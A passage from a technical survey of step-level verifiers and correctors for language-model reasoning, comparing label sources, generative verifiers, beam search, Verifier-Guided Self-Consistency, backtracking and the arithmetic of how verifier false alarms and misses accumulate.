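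Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of label. They measured how well it found first errors on ProcessBench, and how often it picked a solution with the right answer out of eight:

| Source of labels | Training samples | F1 for finding the first error | Right answer, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Stronger model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
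| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The verifier trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the worst at picking answers. A simple majority vote over the eight solutions got 66.2%, better than any of the verifiers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A strict verifier gives these solutions low scores, which hurts its results when only the final answer counts. For checking steps during generation, the F1 column matters more.

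The comparison between rollouts and the stronger model is fair because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, and human experts also marked the test, so some of their lead could come from shared conventions about what counts as an error. A mismatch in such conventions may have lowered the ProcessBench score in *LeanPRM* (2026). Its training labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. During training, the number of flags placed before the benchmark's first error rose from 158 to 379. The paper attributes most of its shortfall on the benchmark to this difference, though without a direct test.

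*LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A step counts as correct if its translation into Lean passes the checker. A mathematically correct step can still fail this check if the translation is faulty. For example, one solution used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the step got a negative label because its Lean translation named the relevant library theorem in a form that the checker did not accept.

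Zhang and colleagues' most useful finding may be that rollouts and a stronger model work well together for labeling errors. They kept only the solutions where both methods agreed on the location of the first error, which was about 40% of the data. A verifier trained on these solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all of the stronger model's labels. The two methods make mistakes for different reasons, so a label they agree on is more likely to be right.

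### From labels to scores

With labels in hand, training a step scorer is simple. Let y_t be the label of step t and r_t the verifier's score for it, a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps:

L = −Σ [ y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t) ]

The first step of the seating problem has a label of 0.3. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 1.64, while a score of 0.3 gives 0.61, the lowest possible loss for that label. Training to reduce the loss moves the score towards the label, so the verifier learns to estimate whatever the labels measure. If they measure success, it learns to estimate success, even if its developers call the output a correctness score.

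How a program should combine step scores depends on what they estimate. Multiplying them makes sense when each is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were. If each score instead estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and it stays at 0.3 for three steps, the product is 0.027 even though the solution still has a 30% chance. Zhang and colleagues found that for verifiers trained on rollouts, the last step's score alone picked better solutions than the product or the minimum. For verifiers trained on human or stronger-model labels, the product and the minimum did better than the last score. Fadeeva and colleagues avoid confusing the two kinds of score by training a model on the success rate of ten continuations, separate from their correctness verifier.

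Zhang and colleagues found little difference between soft and hard labels on unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after filtering, even though soft labels hold more information. They argue that a step is either correct or incorrect, so giving a correct step a label of 0.6 blurs the distinction the verifier has to learn. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

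### Verifiers that write a critique first

A step scorer has to reach its verdict in a single pass over the text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a language model to write out its checking first. It reads the problem x and a solution y, writes a critique v that goes through the solution step by step, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability it gives to "Yes":

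r = p(Yes | x, y, v)

A critique can contain mistakes too, so they sampled 32 critiques of each solution and averaged the scores.

In one example, the critique caught an error that an ordinary scorer missed. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. A solution gave the price of the bundle as $10 × 80% = $8, overlooking the word "each". The ordinary scorer rated this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier recalculated the price as $16 and rated the solution 0.0015.

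The training data consists of critiques followed by the right verdict, and the loss is the same as for a corrector. To get the critiques, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues prompted another language model and kept the critiques whose verdict matched the known label. This filter is weak because a model that guesses is right half the time, so they showed that model a reference solution while it wrote and removed the reference before training. Their labels were for whole solutions, although the critiques discuss individual steps. The verifier was trained only on school problems, but it also helped on much harder competition problems, where using it to choose among 32 solutions raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%.

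Later work applied the idea to single steps and needed few labels. The verifier in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) starts from a model that already reasons at length. After training on 8,000 step labels, about 1% of PRM800K, it found errors better than scorers trained on roughly 100 times as much data. *ScalePRM* replaces known answers with extra computing on each verification. Its training set contains about 63,000 written verifications covering 8,000 problems. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes RL Tango, which trains the generator and a generative step verifier together and bases the rewards for both on final answers. It also covers CAMEL, a more general judge from 2026 that writes out its reflections only when a comparison is uncertain. This should save considerable computing, since writing 32 critiques per solution takes far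 more than producing a single score.

### Deductive Beam Search

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Beam Search*, trained one verifier on both artificial and real errors. The verifier, a small model called DeBERTa-v3-large, takes the problem, the steps so far and a candidate next step, and scores whether the candidate follows from what came before.

In stage one, they took correct solutions from GSM8K and gave each correct step three wrong competitors. In one problem, Randy spends $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream, and the question is how much he had at first. The correct next step is "Randy has 5*4=20 dollars left after buying lunch". The competitors were:

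- **A number swap:** "Randy has 10*4=40 dollars left after buying lunch."
- **A step out of order:** "At first, Randy had a sum of 20+10=30 dollars."
- **An irrelevant step**, about someone eating 65 black cookies.

The out-of-order step is true, but it counts as wrong here because the 20 hasn't been worked out yet. The verifier therefore learns to reject statements that don't follow from the text so far, including some correct ones. A generator that skips ahead may get a low score for a right answer.

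Training uses a margin ranking loss, which compares steps with each other. Let s be the score of the correct step, s′ᵢ the score of competitor i, mᵢ the required margin and αᵢ a weight. In its usual form the loss is:

L = Σ αᵢ max(0, mᵢ − (s − s′ᵢ))

The formula in the paper leaves out the "max", without which the margins would have no effect on training. Zhu and colleagues set the margins at 0.3 for the number swap, 0.6 for the out-of-order step and 0.9 for the irrelevant one. The number swap has the smallest margin because it is close to being right. Suppose the correct step scores 0.8 and the competitors score 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05, in the same order. The first gap is 0.2, 0.1 too small. The second is 0.7, which is large enough. The third is 0.75, 0.15 too small. With equal weights of 1, the loss is the sum of these shortfalls, 0.25.

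Stage two added a generator's own errors to the training data. For each context, Llama2-7b generated ten candidate steps and the stage-one verifier ranked them. The step where the score dropped most became a "hard negative" and replaced the number swap. The other two competitors stayed, and training continued at a tenth of the learning rate. A small generator was chosen because it makes more mistakes and more varied ones.

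The stage-one verifier's low score served as the label for the hard negatives, and nobody checked that they were wrong. If the verifier gave a valid but unusual step a low score, stage two trained it to score such steps even lower. Lightman and colleagues did nearly the opposite when they looked for errors that their verifier had *accepted*. They could do this because a wrong final answer proved that the solution contained an error.

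To test the verifier, Zhu and colleagues mixed 500 correct steps with nine Llama2-7b steps each and had it rank every group of ten:

| Correct step ranked | Verifier | ChatGPT | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41% | 32% | 10% |
| In the top three | 69% | 49% | 30% |
| In the top five | 86% | 67% | 50% |

The verifier is well above chance, but 41% is hard to interpret. The nine sampled steps were assumed to be inferior, but some were probably valid, and the verifier was marked wrong when it preferred one of those. On the other hand, the reference steps all came from the dataset that supplied the stage-one examples, so the verifier may have recognized them by their style.

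During generation, the program samples ten candidates for each next step and keeps the five best partial solutions by verifier score. Accuracy on GSM8K was as follows, where greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and self-consistency takes a majority vote over ten samples:

| Generator | Greedy | Verifier search | Self-consistency | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 22.0% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 32.1% |
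| Llama2-13b | 35.6% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| Llama2-70b | 41.7% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| ChatGPT | 68.8% | 75.9% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

With Llama2-7b, the search gained 9.2 points over greedy decoding but used about 15 times as many tokens. The gain over self-consistency, which also samples many solutions, was 4.0 points, even with a vote added to the search. Without that vote, the search did worse than plain majority voting for the two strongest generators. Zhu and colleagues did not test the stage-one verifier separately in the search, so these results can't show how much training on real errors contributed.

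### Correctors trained on worse and better outputs

All the labels so far mark a step as good or bad, and a corrector also needs a replacement. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, found the replacements among the generator's other attempts. They sampled many outputs for each problem and gave each a value v. For word problems solved by short programs, v was 1 if the program printed the right answer and 0 if not. They then paired a worse output y with a better one y′ and trained the corrector to turn the first into the second. They chose pairs with probability proportional to:

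exp( α (v(y′) − v(y)) + β s(y, y′) )

Here s measures how similar the two outputs are, and α and β set the weights. The similarity term favours small repairs over complete rewrites. In one case, the generator's program gave an answer in minutes when the question asked for hours, and the corrector added a division by 60. Training gradually added the corrector's own attempts to the pool, so the corrector had more pairs to learn from.

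The corrector revised whole programs after the generator had finished them, so this was offline correction. With GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small and old model, as both generator and corrector, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.57% to 21.26%. When Welleck and colleagues used the answer key to apply the corrector only to wrong programs, accuracy was 24.22%. The 2.96-point difference comes from correct programs that the corrector broke, which were about a third of the programs that were correct to begin with.

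The training data probably explains this. Each pair starts from an output that is worse than its target, so with values of 0 and 1 the corrector saw only wrong programs as input. It was never trained to leave a correct program unchanged, whereas *PiVe* and *REFINER* both trained on intact examples for that purpose. This did little damage here because the generator was nearly always wrong. With a generator that was right 80% of the time, breaking a third of the correct outputs would lower accuracy by about 27 percentage points, while repairing every wrong output would raise it by only 20.

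### Checking a different generator

A verifier trained on one generator's errors may later be used on another's, if only because developers often replace their generators. Some evidence suggests that it can still help. Zhu and colleagues trained a verifier on Llama2-7b's errors, and it also improved ChatGPT's results. Welleck and colleagues applied a corrector trained on GPT-Neo's programs to those of GPT-3 Instruct, a far larger model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.8% to 45.0%, nearly as much as with a corrector trained on GPT-3 Instruct's own programs (45.9%). But they corrected only programs already known to be wrong, so the figures don't measure how often the correctors would break correct ones.

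Wang and colleagues had less success. When a 7-billion-parameter verifier chose among a 70-billion-parameter generator's solutions, the results were worse than a majority vote, though a large verifier clearly helped a small generator. They also found that their rollout labels, made for solutions from open models, trained a better verifier for those models than PRM800K did, which they attributed partly to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4. However, their dataset was also four times larger. In Zhang and colleagues' later comparison, the model trained on PRM800K was the best at finding errors in solutions from a dozen other models, so accurate labels may matter more than training on solutions from the same generator.

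A verifier can become less useful even when the generator is the same model trained further. Wang and colleagues used a verifier's scores as rewards to train Mistral-7B. Before this training, choosing the solution that the verifier scored highest out of 256 solved 37.3% of the MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the majority vote did better, with 42.3% compared with 41.1%. They suspect that the verifier was too weak for the improved generator. Another possible reason is that the generator was trained on this verifier's scores, so its remaining errors were disproportionately ones that the verifier accepted. In the *SAPO* experiments, Chen and colleagues retrained the verifier along with the generator in every round, and the two agreed best when they came from the same round.

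## How the verifier intervenes during decoding

The decoding algorithm, the program that runs the generator, determines how the verifier's output is used. In experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, two decoding algorithms with the same generator and step verifier differed by 16 percentage points in average accuracy.

Most designs use one of five interventions. Each starts from the problem and the steps written so far:

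| Intervention | Input from the verifier | Action | Output | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | Verdict or score | Discard the step and sample another | One solution | One more step per rejection | The generator repeats its mistake |
| Beam search | Score for each candidate | Extend several partial solutions and keep the best few | Several solutions | Many candidates per step | All survivors share an overrated error |
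| Backtrack | Verdict | Delete recent text and generate it again | One solution | The deleted text | Correct work is lost |
| Rewrite | Replacement step | Put it in the text and continue | One solution by two authors | One rewrite per rejection | A correct step becomes wrong |
| Give feedback | Explanation | Insert a message and let the generator repair the step | One solution | The message and a new attempt | The generator ignores good feedback or follows bad feedback |

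### Resampling a step

False alarms do little harm when the program resamples, because the generator just writes another step, which is probably correct too. The hypothetical verifier from the table of verdicts accepted 855 of 900 correct steps and 30 of 100 wrong ones. If the program resamples until this verifier accepts a step, 855 of every 885 accepted steps are correct. Accuracy per step rises from 90% to 96.6%, and the generator writes only 1.13 candidates per step on average. A corrector with the same error rates would replace 115 of the 1,000 steps, including 45 correct ones, so it would raise accuracy only if more than 39% of its replacements were correct.

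This calculation is optimistic because it treats each new sample as an independent attempt, while a generator may repeat its mistake, as Wu and colleagues' models did. A resampling program therefore needs a limit on attempts and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work early checking can save. Suppose a generator writes 20 binary digits by flipping a coin, and the only valid output is 20 zeros. If a program checks only finished strings, the generator must write about a million of them on average to get a valid one. If a perfect verifier checks each digit as it appears, the generator needs about two attempts per digit, or 40 digits in all.

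The verifier in this example judges whether the text so far can still lead to a valid output, not how likely it is to do so. Suppose instead that a three-digit binary string is valid if it contains at least one zero. Fair sampling would produce each of the seven valid strings with probability 1/7. Digit-by-digit rejection produces 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/8, because the verifier accepts 11 even though half its continuations are invalid. The uneven sampling is harmless if the user needs only one valid output, but it could bias a vote over many.

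### Beam search

Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once, as in *Deductive Beam Search*. Fadeeva and colleagues tested a version that keeps five. At each step, the generator proposes five continuations of each partial solution, and the program scores all 25 and keeps the best five, whichever partial solution they came from. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring solution or takes a majority vote over all five. The score can be the product of the verifier's step scores or a separate estimate of eventual success.

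Step scores favour steps that are easy to get right. One problem defined a sequence by x₁ = a and xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ + 1. The task was to find the largest k for which the first k numbers of the form 2^(xₙ) − 1 could all be prime. Beam search computed each term from x₂ to x₂₁. These steps were correct and scored about 1, but none helped to find the answer.

Estimates of eventual success can also be wrong. In a problem about coin flips, beam search listed three different cases and then calculated the first one three times, while the estimated chance of success rose from 0.83 to 0.90.

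The surviving solutions also tend to be alike, since all five can extend the same partial solution. On a sample of MATH problems, Fadeeva and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average textual overlap between finished solutions. Diversity was 0.15 for beam search and 0.49 for independent samples.

A wider search can lower accuracy, because the program picks the candidate with the highest score, and more candidates give it more chances to pick one that the verifier overrates. On samples of 100 problems from outside the verifier's training domain, beam search with step scores began to get worse on competition mathematics when it used about five partial solutions with five candidates for each. On science questions, it began to get worse at about three partial solutions with three candidates for each.

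### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Fadeeva and colleagues' own method, Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency (VGSC), is a form of resampling for an unreliable verifier. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the generator writes solution y to problem x, and V(y | x) the product of the verifier's step scores. VGSC tries to sample solutions with probability proportional to:

P(y | x) × V(y | x)^α

The exponent α sets how much weight the verifier's score gets. At α = 0, the formula gives the generator's ordinary distribution. At α = 1, if V is exactly the probability that a solution is correct, it gives the generator's distribution conditioned on the solution being correct. Higher values favour high-scoring solutions more strongly.

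Suppose a generator writes a wrong solution 80% of the time and the correct one 20% of the time. The verifier scores one of them 0.9 and the other 0.3. The chance of sampling the correct solution is then:

| α | Verifier prefers the correct solution | Verifier prefers the wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.1% |

To sample one step at a time, the program has to consider what each step leads to. The exact probability of choosing next step y_t is proportional to:

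P(y_t) × V(y_t)^α × Q(y₁, …, y_t)

Here P and V are conditional on the problem and the earlier steps. Q is the average of V^α over everything the generator might write afterwards. This factor would fix the distortion in the three-digit example by giving 11 a weight of one half.

Computing Q exactly would mean sampling many continuations of every candidate. VGSC uses a prediction instead, from the model that Fadeeva and colleagues trained on the success rate of ten continuations. Both models start from the same 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The algorithm is:

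1. Sample a candidate step from the generator.
2. Compute its weight w = V^α × Q^α, where Q is now the predicted chance of success.
3. Accept the candidate with probability w. Otherwise sample another, up to five in total.
4. If the program has rejected all five, fall back on choosing one of them with probability proportional to w / (1 − w).
5. Continue until the solution is complete, produce five solutions independently, and take a majority vote.

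The algorithm puts an exponent on Q that the exact formula doesn't have. If the verifier's scores were always 0 or 1, raising them to a power would change nothing, and Q would be the plain chance of success at every α. Raising that chance to the tenth power makes the algorithm much stricter. A step with V = 0.95 and Q = 0.7 has a weight of 0.67 at α = 1 but only 0.017 at α = 10. With five such candidates, the algorithm would reject all of them 0.4% of the time at α = 1 and 92% at α = 10.

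In the experiments, VGSC used the fallback in about 46% of steps at α = 1 and 67% at α = 10. Fadeeva and colleagues call this relatively infrequent, which fits the rates on MATH (11% and 20%) but not those on the competition problems of OlympiadBench (44% and 81%). They prove that accepted candidates follow the intended distribution exactly if the weights are exact, and that the error from the fallback shrinks quickly as the cap rises. But at the best-performing setting, VGSC used the fallback for most steps, making a weighted choice among five candidates.

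For the main comparison, the generator was Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, a small mathematics model. The verifier's training domain includes MATH but not the other four benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, science, common sense and logic puzzles. Weighted voting samples complete solutions and weights each vote by the verifier's score. The averages in the third column follow from the published results for each benchmark:

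| Method | MATH | Average of the other four | Tokens per problem | Computing (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6% | 42.2% | 587 | 2 |
| Self-consistency, 25 samples | 76.5% | 51.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Weighted voting, 25 samples | 80.5% | 54.2% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search, step scores | 77.4% | 38.1% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search, predicted success, with vote | 79.0% | 56.1% | 12,639 | 217 |
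| VGSC, α = 1 | 80.1% | 54.4% | 10,138 | 195 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 81.1% | 58.6% | 15,179 | 290 |

Outside the verifier's domain, beam search with step scores did worse than taking a single sample without a verifier. VGSC at α = 10 did best in both columns. It beat weighted voting by 0.6 points on MATH and 4.4 points elsewhere, perhaps because the generator solved fewer of those other problems unaided, which left more room for guidance to help.

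VGSC at α = 10 generated about as many tokens as self-consistency but used 6.5 times the computing, because a 7-billion-parameter model had to read everything that a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote. With the same computing, self-consistency could have taken about 160 samples. Averaged over all five benchmarks, weighted voting scored 59.4% with the product of the step scores as the weight and 61.1% with the lowest step score, compared with 63.1% for VGSC.

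The gain also varied with the generator. With Llama 3.2 3B, VGSC reached 63.3% at best and weighted voting 55.3%, though VGSC used more than twice as many tokens. With Gemma3 4B, they were nearly tied at 70.4% and 70.2%. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a much smaller verifier, with about 20 million parameters, that takes the generator's internal state as input. It added very little computation, but VGSC's best average with this verifier was 56.2%, hardly better than the 55.5% of plain self-consistency.

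VGSC can also lead the generator away from a right answer. One question asked whether the word "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The correct answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. Most of the generator's unguided samples were correct, but the verifier preferred solutions based on the claim that pink has nothing to do with parrots or property. As a result, both VGSC and weighted voting gave the wrong answer.

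### Backtracking

Resampling the latest step doesn't help if the problem began earlier, so backtracking deletes more text. In the algorithm from Botta and colleagues, the verifier checks the text after every new token. If the verifier rejects the text, the algorithm deletes the last B tokens, generates B new ones by choosing the most probable token each time, and then returns to ordinary sampling. It can do this at most Q times (unrelated to the Q in VGSC). Choosing the most probable tokens is meant to bring the text back closer to the generator's training data.

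Botta and colleagues tested the idea on bracket sequences such as [()], where brackets must close in the right order. They trained a small language model on sequences of 32 brackets, mostly round ones, until it completed similar sequences perfectly. When the prompts were mostly square brackets, it completed 94.2% of them correctly.

The verifier was a single linear layer with 1,024 weights that took the generator's internal representation of the text as input. For training and validation, Botta and colleagues collected 441 sequences that ended in one of the generator's real errors and 441 correct ones of similar length. The verifier was right on 93% of held-out examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

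They first tested deletion without the verifier. A program that knows the grammar had located the errors, and the generator went back a set number of tokens from just before each error and tried again:

| Tokens erased | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

Botta and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text causes the generator's mistakes, so replacing more of it helps more. The largest deletions may also have made the task easier. The prompts took up at least 25 of the 32 tokens in a sequence, so erasing eight tokens seems to have removed part of the prompt too.

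When the trained verifier chose where to backtrack, deleting four tokens once gave 50.0% correct completions, and deleting six tokens once gave 60.4%. Allowing up to four deletions of six tokens raised accuracy to 92.1%. These tests used prompts on which the generator was known to fail, the same kind that had supplied the verifier's training errors. On 10,000 new prompts, up to four deletions of four tokens cut failures from 240 to 179, about a quarter. This result is probably the best guide to how well the method would work in use. The reduction was larger, from 462 to 200, when the generator sampled from all possible tokens instead of leaving out the least likely ones.

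They then applied the method to CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, which had to write test cases for a simple Python function. The measure was the share of requested test cases that were both correct and different from one another:

| Verifier | Correct and distinct test cases |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Random verdicts | 66.3% |
| Trained | 71.4% |
| Rule-based, always right | 71.9% |

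The trained verifier did almost as well as a perfect one, so the generator's ability was probably the limit. The gain of 5.4 points is uncertain, since the result without a verifier had a standard error of 4.2. When Botta and colleagues raised the trained verifier's backtracking quota from four deletions to ten, the score fell to 69.2%. They suspect that each unnecessary deletion gives the generator another opportunity to make a mistake. Intervening only when the verifier gave the text less than a 10% chance of being correct also worked better than using a threshold of 50%.

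Choosing the best of several candidates for each line, a simpler relative of beam search, scored 68.4% with two candidates and 55.9% with eight. Always taking the top-scoring line may produce more repeated test cases, which the measure doesn't count.

### Online and offline correction

In online correction, a corrector rewrites a step before the generator writes the next one. In offline correction, it repairs the output after generation has finished, as in *PiVe* and Welleck and colleagues' work.

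In the problem about two books and a pen, suppose the generator uses its wrong price of $26 for the books and gets a total of $29. An offline corrector that changes 26 to 24 also has to find and change the 29. In a long derivation, it may have to rewrite everything after the error, which gives it more chances to introduce a new one. An online corrector changes only the first line, and the generator then computes 24 + 3.

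An online corrector has less information than an offline one, because a later contradiction that would expose an error hasn't been generated yet. If the corrector introduces an error, the generator builds on a false step that it didn't write. Thatikonda and colleagues measured this kind of harm in translation into logic. Offline correction leaves the original output intact, so a program can still compare the two versions and reject the repair.

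*Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) compares sentence-by-sentence correction with rewriting the whole answer. In the paper's system, Streaming-VR, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model judges each sentence in the context of those before it, and GPT-4o rewrites the rejected sentences. The verifier was trained on artificial errors, which GPT-4o created by adding false information to reference answers. The whole-answer version uses the same verdicts, but GPT-4o rewrites the entire answer if any sentence fails.

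On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers, the scores for factual correctness were:

| Model that wrote the answer | Uncorrected | Whole answer rewritten | Rejected sentences rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 |

With GPT-4o as the rewriting model, the corrected answers scored between 29.4 and 29.6, whichever model wrote the originals. Correction considerably improved the two smaller models' scores but lowered GPT-4o's by more than five points. Ko and colleagues attribute the drop to overcorrection, in which GPT-4o rewrote answers that were already good. For Llama's answers, replacing GPT-4o as the rewriting model affected the score far more than changing the verifier. The score was 24.3 when Llama did the rewriting and 23.7 when Mistral did, which was no improvement over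 the uncorrected answers.

Ko and colleagues found that rewriting single sentences on ASQA needed about 40% fewer new tokens than rewriting whole answers. However, they ran the experiment on finished answers split into sentences. They gave GPT-4o the corrected sentences when it rewrote later ones, but the original generator never continued from a correction. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether correcting a sentence early prevents later errors.

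The results offer some evidence that errors spread. Among Llama's flawed answers, the verifier rejected every sentence from the first error to the end in 26% of cases on ASQA and 49% on a second dataset. These figures seem to include answers in which only the last sentence was wrong, which would inflate them.

### Feedback and restarts

The generator can receive a criticism and try again instead of accepting a replacement. This suits a verifier that is better at finding errors than at fixing them. *REFINER* uses short templates for the criticism, while *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses written comments on every step.

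If STRIDE's verifier finds the first error at step 4, the generator restarts from four places. It restarts once from step 4, with the criticism in its context, and once each from steps 1, 2 and 3, with an instruction to continue from there. The earlier restarts help if the verifier has misplaced the error, or if an earlier step was correct but led in an unhelpful direction. The verifier often misplaced errors. Its accuracy at locating them, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 8% to 68% during training.

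STRIDE uses the restarts only for training. The generator learns from those that reach the right answer, and at test time it writes a single solution without a verifier. The comparison of restart methods is still useful for anyone designing a live system. The third column below gives the chance of reaching the right answer after a failed first attempt:

| Restart from | Written feedback | Repaired | MATH-500 accuracy after training |
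|---|---|---|---|
| First error only | No | 1.2% | 74.8% |
| First error only | Yes | 3.4% | 78.5% |
| Every step up to the first error | No | 3.8% | 79.1% |
| Every step up to the first error | Yes | 6.8% | 84.6% |

Training without any restarts gave 74.6%. Feedback and earlier restarts each roughly tripled the repair rate, and combining them raised it further. Even 6.8% is low, but the generator had failed these problems on every attempt. The program restarted only solutions that the answer key had shown to be wrong, so these figures don't include the damage a live verifier could do by interrupting a correct solution.

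### Checking while the generator keeps writing

If the generator waits for the verifier after every step, even a perfect solution takes longer. Alternatively, the generator can keep writing while the verifier checks the step, and the new text is deleted if the verifier rejects it.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, although most of its verifiers are ordinary code. At intervals, the system copies the generator and prompts the copy to output something that a program can check, such as the moves made so far through a maze, while the original continues generating. If the check fails, the system deletes everything the original has written since the copy was made, inserts the verifier's feedback and resumes from there. It allows five corrections and then returns "No solution". Some steps have to wait for the check because deleting text can't undo them. For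 instance, an agent that handles customer orders shouldn't issue a refund until the verifier has approved it.

Bhat and colleagues also tested a program that checked only final answers. Both methods used the same verifiers and allowed up to four attempts. With reliable checks, intervening early helped on all three kinds of task. Checking during generation solved 97.9% of the mazes, compared with 88.8% for checking only final answers. The figures were 85.3% and 74.8% for questions about maps, and 76.5% and 64.0% for programming tasks.

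Bhat and colleagues point out that a trained process reward model could replace the code, but it would use more computing. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) uses a computer algebra system for a similar scheme, partly because a verifier model competes with the generator for the same processors. Ko and colleagues could not run their verifier alongside the generator, so they timed the repairs separately. Repairing an answer sentence by sentence took 3.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 seconds for rewriting the whole answer. But the rewriting model in this test was Llama, which had barely improved the answers on ASQA.

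A trained verifier would also raise more false alarms than exact code. Bhat and colleagues worked out conditions under which feedback can't reduce the chance of a correct solution, however many steps it has. Let δ be the chance that a correct solution goes wrong at the next step without any intervention, and γ the chance that a wrong one recovers by itself. Feedback is safe if:

- a correct solution is at least as likely to stay correct as a wrong one is to recover, so 1 − δ ≥ γ;
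- feedback on a real error repairs it with probability at least γ;
- the verifier raises no false alarms, or a correct solution stays correct after one with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first two conditions are easy to meet, but the third is hard. If the generator normally stays correct 99% of the time, a false alarm must derail no more than 1% of correct solutions. *REFINER*'s generator would probably fail this condition because it had learned to rely on its feedback. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a verifier that fails the third can still be useful if it catches enough real errors.

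## How a verifier's mistakes accumulate

Even a low error rate becomes a problem when a verifier has to judge every step of a long output. Take an invented verifier that rejects 2% of correct steps, each independently of the others. If the generator writes 50 correct steps in a row, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

With a false alarm rate of 5%, like that of the verifier in the table of verdicts, the chance is 92%. To keep that chance below 5%, the verifier would have to reject no more than about one correct step in 1,000.

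In practice, false alarms are not independent. The survey *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. This clustering leaves more solutions without a false alarm than the formula predicts, but the false alarms fall on hard problems, where correct solutions are scarce.

### When a corrector breaks even

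How much damage a false alarm does depends on what happens to the rejected step. For a corrector, a simple condition compares the steps it repairs with the steps it breaks. It uses five quantities:

- e, the chance that the generator gets a step wrong;
- d, the share of wrong steps that the verifier detects;
- r, the share of detected errors that the corrector repairs;
- f, the false alarm rate, or share of correct steps that the verifier rejects;
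- h, the share of false alarms that turn a correct step into a wrong one.

Out of all steps, the corrector repairs a share e·d·r and breaks a share (1 − e)·f·h. It raises accuracy per step only if:

e·d·r > (1 − e)·f·h

Suppose that d = 0.8, r = 0.6, f = 0.05 and h = 0.5. These are invented values for a fairly good corrector. The result depends on the generator:

| Generator's error rate | Steps repaired | Steps broken | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
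|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.60% | 2.00% | 80% | 87.6% |
| 5% | 2.40% | 2.38% | 95% | 95.0% |
| 2% | 0.96% | 2.45% | 98% | 96.5% |

When the generator errs on 5% of steps, the corrector fixes about as many steps as it breaks (2.40% of all steps against 2.38%), so the extra computing barely improves accuracy. At an error rate of 2%, the same corrector breaks more steps than it fixes. If steps are independent, the chance of ten correct steps in a row falls from 82% to 70%. To help this generator, the corrector would need a false alarm rate below 2%, and for a generator that errs on 0.5% of steps, the rate would have to be below 0.5%.

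A better generator may also make errors that are harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger one's. These figures are for whole responses, not individual steps. Still, if d fell to 0.17 in the example above, the corrector would break even at an error rate of about 20% instead of 5%. Developers who upgrade their generator but keep the old corrector should therefore remeasure all five quantities.

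The condition is much easier to meet if the program resamples rejected steps. Suppose it draws one new step and keeps it without another check. If the new step is an independent attempt, it is right with probability 1 − e, so r = 1 − e and h = e. Most of the terms then cancel, which leaves:

d > f

Resampling helps whenever the verifier rejects wrong steps more often than correct ones, no matter how good the generator is. A generator that tends to repeat its mistakes has a lower r, which reduces the benefit of resampling, but h stays small.

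The condition counts steps and not final answers. If the generator usually recovers from errors, repaired steps and broken steps both matter less.

### Selecting what the verifier overrates

Misses accumulate too, because a search discards the candidates the verifier rejects and keeps the wrong ones it accepts. Suppose that 10% of candidates are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 90 right ones and 90 wrong ones, so half of what it accepts is wrong even though it judged 90% of the candidates correctly. On a harder problem where only 1% of candidates are right, the same acceptance rates would give 9 right ones and 99 wrong ones.

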